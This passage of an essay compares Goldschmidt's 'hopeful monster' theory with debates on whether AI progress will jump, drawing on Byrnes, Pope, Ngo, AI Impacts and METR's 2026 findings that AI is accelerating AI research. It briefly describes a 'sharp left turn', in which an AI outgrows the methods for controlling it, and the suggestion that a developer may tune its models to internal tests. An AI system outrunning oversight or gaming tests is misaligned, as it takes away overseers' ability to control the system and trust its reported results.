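Christiano does not expect this with AI. Developers try to make each system useful, so they should find the easy improvements early and usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies similarly to what it calls the "hominid variation" argument. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) If evolution had selected for humanlike success all along, it could have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains and a weaker form of human abilities. In AI, the equivalent would be a series of moderately capable systems before the very capable one.

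AI Impacts gives a similar answer to the argument from brain size. If more hardware brought disproportionately large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it, unless something had suddenly made the extra hardware more valuable. AI Impacts considers both arguments weak but not refuted. It would take them more seriously if research showed that individual humans, and not just human groups, are far better than apes at something evolution was selecting for.

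Ngo objects that developers may miss simple, powerful changes too. He suspects that nobody would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from culture before seeing an example of it. AI researchers have made comparable mistakes. Many dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's systems, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

Ngo thinks that modern AI makes such oversights more likely. Developers choose a training method, but the training process sets the numbers inside the network, and people understand the result poorly. Developers may also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other abilities follow, which would be selecting for the wrong thing, much as evolution did. If an idea works better with more computing power, discovering it late will produce a bigger jump because developers will have more power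 available.

Ngo put the chance that people will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to AI at 30%, but stressed that his estimates were very rough. He gave even odds that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. A comment on his post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, argues that there must have been such changes for humans to evolve, unless one lucky mutation altered 50 things at once, all necessary for culture. That alternative is close to Goldschmidt's systemic mutation, and the commenter doubts that Ngo has it in mind.

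Ngo shows that developers could repeat evolution's oversight, but he also gives a reason the effects might be smaller. An animal must do everything well enough to survive, but an AI system can be useful when it does only part of a job, because people can do the rest. Developers therefore have a reason to build partial versions that evolution would have eliminated.

### Whether culture explains the human leap

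Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, gives a more specific explanation in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). In a "sharp left turn", an AI system's abilities suddenly become more general and the methods for controlling it don't keep up. Pope argues that the human leap came from removing a bottleneck, when humans found a way to pass on much more of what they learned. Other animals also learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die, and only slight genetic changes carry over.

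Pope illustrates the size of the bottleneck with a calculation. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn becomes part of their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The calculation treats one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, which is little more than a guess. But even if that guess overstates culture's speed by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be about 100 times as fast. On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, but the amount of knowledge passed on to later generations rose suddenly.

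He finds no comparable waste in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large system, rather than millions of small ones that they then delete. They usually train each new system from scratch, but reusing the work put into the old ones would save little. If each system uses ten times as much computing power as its predecessor, all the earlier systems together used only about 11% as much as the latest.

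One difficulty for Pope is that many animals also learn from their parents, so passing on knowledge does not by itself explain why only humans built civilizations. Something must have let human knowledge grow from one generation to the next, and that could have been a threshold of the kind described above.

The best answer to Pope is that AI may have a different bottleneck with a similar effect. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests long-term memory and continuous learning as candidates. A group of mathematicians can spend a month learning something and build on it the next month. A system that stops learning when its training ends cannot do this, and if developers removed that limit, its knowledge could accumulate quickly. Yudkowsky had similarly suggested in 2013 that humans may have only just crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to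 another or make thousands of copies of their best scientist. AI systems might be able to do both.

This answer shows that a second leap through shared learning is possible, but not that it would be abrupt. Developers already have partial substitutes for such learning, such as training new systems on text that older ones produced, and they could improve these gradually. Pope accepts that AI could advance very fast if it did AI research or refined its own training data, and denies only that human evolution is evidence for this.

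### Engineers in place of evolution

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questions the comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In the analogy he rejects, people run an automated search that produces an intelligent system, as evolution produced the human brain. The search does most of the design, and the finished system can then think without it. Byrnes doubts that the development of AGI will fit all of this description. He prefers to compare the genome to a program's code, learning during life to training, and the adult to the trained system. Engineers take the place of evolution because they write the code.

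Byrnes supports this with the history of engineering. People who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding machines over many generations. He also considers what is worth leaving to an automated search. A program that labels photographs is very complicated but takes little computation to run, so a search can try millions of versions. A learning algorithm may take weeks to run but rests on a few simple principles, so people can design it themselves.

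GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, was the awkward case for Byrnes. Engineers designed its training method, but an automated search produced the trained model's ability to learn, in a limited sense, from the text it is given. Byrnes thought this kind of learning would not be enough by itself for AGI. Later language models have kept this ability and become far more capable, which suggests that automated search can do more of the design work than he expected.

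If Byrnes is right, the speed of human evolution is weak evidence about the speed of AI progress. Progress may still not be smooth. He expects new learning algorithms to improve on the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and one of them could bring a large gain.

Engineers can also take steps that evolution cannot. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which has evolved very few times because half-formed wheels are rarely useful to an animal. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build it. Fisher's argument against large steps assumed that mutations are random, but engineers choose their changes. Replacing evolution with engineers therefore weakens the human precedent for a leap in AI, but also one of the main biological reasons to doubt that a leap could succeed.

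## Whether AI advances by single large steps

For a hopeful monster to succeed, the mutation had to produce a viable animal, the animal had to find a mate, and its descendants had to do well enough to spread. AI development has a counterpart for each stage, but some of the biological objections apply to AI better than others.

| In evolution | In AI development | Does the objection carry over? |
|---|---|---|
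| Mutation | A change in design or training | Partly: big changes often fail, but engineers choose and repair them |
| Survival | The new system works at all | Yes, but a failure costs money and the developer can try again |
| Mating | Copying and adoption | No: a program needs no partner |
| Natural selection | Testing by developers and users | Partly: developers can persist with an idea before it is useful |

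Being able to repair a failed design makes the greatest difference. Suppose all ten parts of a new design must be right, and each attempt at a part has an even chance of success. Someone who redoes all ten at random after each failure will succeed about once in 1,000 tries. An engineer who can test each part separately and keep the ones that work needs about two tries per part, or 20 in all. This advantage shrinks if faults appear only when parts are combined, or only in a very large and expensive training run.

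AI doesn't have the mate problem, because a developer can run a finished system on thousands of machines at once. Copying can amplify a leap, but it doesn't produce one by itself. AI Impacts points out that new software usually replaces slightly worse software that was already on just as many machines.

A design that works still needs a use. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it for voyages to the Far East, but that route never had enough traffic, and the ship lost money for years. In Goldschmidt's terms, it was a monster that found its niche late, when later owners used it to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic.

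### An undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes (2025) expects a leap in AI capability, although he rejects the comparison between evolution and AI development. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that large language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to discover. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit in a fairly small genome and seems to consist largely of one learning algorithm repeated across the cortex, the brain's outer layer. With that design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors had needed.

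He expects a system built on such an algorithm to need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics chip. He thinks that once the system was clearly relevant to AGI, making it superintelligent would take another 0–30 person-years of research. That might take two years at most, and the whole change might happen within a single training run.

The estimate is so low because Byrnes thinks the system would have to work things out for itself, whereas language models acquire abilities quickly by imitating human text. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before the system did anything impressive. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more.

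Byrnes's view is the closest parallel to Goldschmidt in the debate about AI. Goldschmidt thought that a species could diversify into local races forever without becoming a new species. Byrnes likewise thinks that developers can improve language models forever without reaching superintelligence. Both say that the next stage needs a different system, but Byrnes does not think the new system has to arrive complete. It could spend years as an unimpressive research project, so the leap would mainly be in what it could do for the outside world.

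Christiano argues that progress would be smooth because developers would use every easy advantage, such as more speed or more copies, to make up for a system's weaknesses before it reached human level. Byrnes replies that there must then be a specific obstacle that leaves the system impressive but keeps it short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. That is a weak reason to conclude that none exists, and it resembles Goldschmidt's mistake of inferring a leap because he couldn't picture the intermediate steps.

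Byrnes concedes that breakthroughs in very profitable technologies could rarely have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. The long delay supports his point that strong incentives don't guarantee early discovery, but it isn't evidence about whether an idea of the kind he describes exists in AI.

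The history of language models shows that one innovation can matter a great deal without causing a visible jump. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. Growth in computing power still contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did.

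Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, then tried to trace the gains from better methods to particular innovations. Most of the gains they could explain came from a single change, replacing an older network design with the transformer. But the transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so developers gained the benefit gradually as they built larger models. If researchers had discovered the transformer several years later, they could have applied it at large scale immediately, and it might have looked like a leap. Ngo warned about this situation, and it is also the most plausible way for Byrnes to be right.

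### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of emergent abilities, skills such as arithmetic that are nearly absent in smaller AI models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, drew attention because nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how the models were scored. Language models produce text in short pieces called tokens. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its expected score is *p*¹⁰.

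| Accuracy per token | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the whole answer | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a model scores only if it gets all of them right. Raising its accuracy on each step from 60% to 80% adds about 10 percentage points to its score, and raising it from 80% to 95% adds another 49. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task, even though its accuracy had been rising all along. Schaeffer and colleagues found that apparent jumps tended to disappear when they gave partial credit. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough measure.

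Partial credit isn't always the better measure, though. A computer program with one wrong line may not run at all, so its user sees a jump even if the model that wrote it improved smoothly. Scoring also doesn't explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, and this threshold remained under a smoother measure of performance.

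Biologists had met the same problem long before. In the 1930s the geneticist Sewall Wright crossed guinea pigs with three toes on each hind foot with others that had four. The first generations looked as if one gene controlled the extra toe, but further crosses didn't fit that explanation. Wright concluded that several genes contributed to an underlying quantity and that the toe developed only when this quantity passed a threshold. Geneticists call these threshold traits. Goldschmidt's theory of rates relied on thresholds too, since a trait appeared only if a reaction yielded enough product in time.

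Suppose the underlying quantity follows a bell curve, and only animals at least three standard deviations above the starting average grow the toe. About 0.1% will have it. If selection then raises the average by one standard deviation at a time, the share rises to 2.3%, then 16%, then 50%. The steps are equal, but most of the visible change comes at the end. An abrupt new trait, or an abrupt new ability in an AI model, is therefore poor evidence of one large change underneath. The underlying quantity may still be easy to forecast if somebody knows what to measure and where the threshold lies.

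### Jumps in other technologies

The history of technology gives a rough idea of how often large jumps occur. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity has been growing by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years ahead of its trend.

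AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate in 20 of them, and to at least a century in 15. Many of those trends were too irregular for a jump to stand out, and only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with the past. These included the steamship *Great Eastern* and nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times more energy for their weight than earlier explosives. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so these figures overstate how common jumps are in general.

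A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, classified 12 of 50 technologies as having involved a "big" discontinuity. Its author guessed that a third of these, or 8% of the total, might meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, compared with the 32% of AI Impacts' own trends that had at least one large, clear jump. Either way, such jumps are uncommon but too frequent for forecasters to ignore.

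Some of the jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Early aircraft could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, so their gradual gains in speed did not affect the record for the fastest crossing until 1919, when an aircraft flew the distance of about 1,600 miles without stopping, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. A similar jump came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew, and Grace notes that observers could have predicted it by watching rockets improve faster than aircraft.

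The survey included two trends in AI, and neither had a jump that put it ten or more years ahead of its earlier rate of progress. The best chess programs improved so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a gain four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that transformed image recognition, was also only a few years ahead, although the researchers had just two years of earlier results for comparison.

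Ten years is a demanding standard for a field that moves as fast as AI. A more recent candidate for a large step is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The title of one analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, implies that the model is about six months ahead of the trend, which is a twentieth of AI Impacts' minimum. But six months matters more in AI than in shipbuilding. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had found that the length of the tasks AI could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the length nearly triples in six months.

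The analysis of Mythos raises two possible explanations for the gain, neither of which involves a new kind of mind. One is that Anthropic used more computing power than its own trend would suggest, in which case the gain might be temporary and later models would return to a slower pace. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal tests.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Goldschmidt's theory had no equivalent of an AI system that helps to design its successor. A hopeful monster could found a lineage, but it did not make the next useful mutation come sooner. Some real mutations raise an organism's mutation rate, but they produce harmful changes along with useful ones, whereas an AI system that does good research improves the search for better systems.

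Suppose each generation of AI is better than the last by the same amount, and the first takes 12 months to develop. If every generation then shortens the development of the next by 20%, the tenth takes less than two months, and all ten take about four and a half years instead of ten. This is a fast takeoff without a discontinuity, because no generation brings an unusually large improvement. AI Impacts recognized this possibility in its discussion of feedback loops, but doubted that the loop would run so far, because such loops are common and very few come to dominate the world. A shortage of chips or good ideas could stop the intervals from shrinking.

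METR investigated whether AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. From August to October 2026, its staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, measured on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

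The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method and falling to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks also have clear right answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

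If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each normally supplies half of the growth, doubling the total without faster growth in computing power requires methods to improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and gets a range of four to nine, then raises it to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

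An acceleration can also look like a leap when there are few observations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including the unreleased models shows a sustained acceleration.

Forecasters can be badly surprised even when there is no jump. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated from METR's figures that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 had been below 4%. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They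 gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In one of their simpler calculations, AI reaches the first milestone by the end of 2027 even if progress gets no faster than it is now, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on the feedback loop.

Developers may also cross an important threshold without noticing at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

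Models' weak research judgement may slow the loop down. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Training a model to choose a promising research direction, when the result may take months to appear, is harder than training it on problems whose answers a computer can check.

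These findings count partly against Byrnes's view and partly for it. He expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to programming libraries and search engines, and a doubling of progress would far exceed what he expected. But he would also expect weak judgement if the models lack something essential. If that weakness persists, further progress may depend on the new algorithm he describes, which language models could help researchers find sooner.
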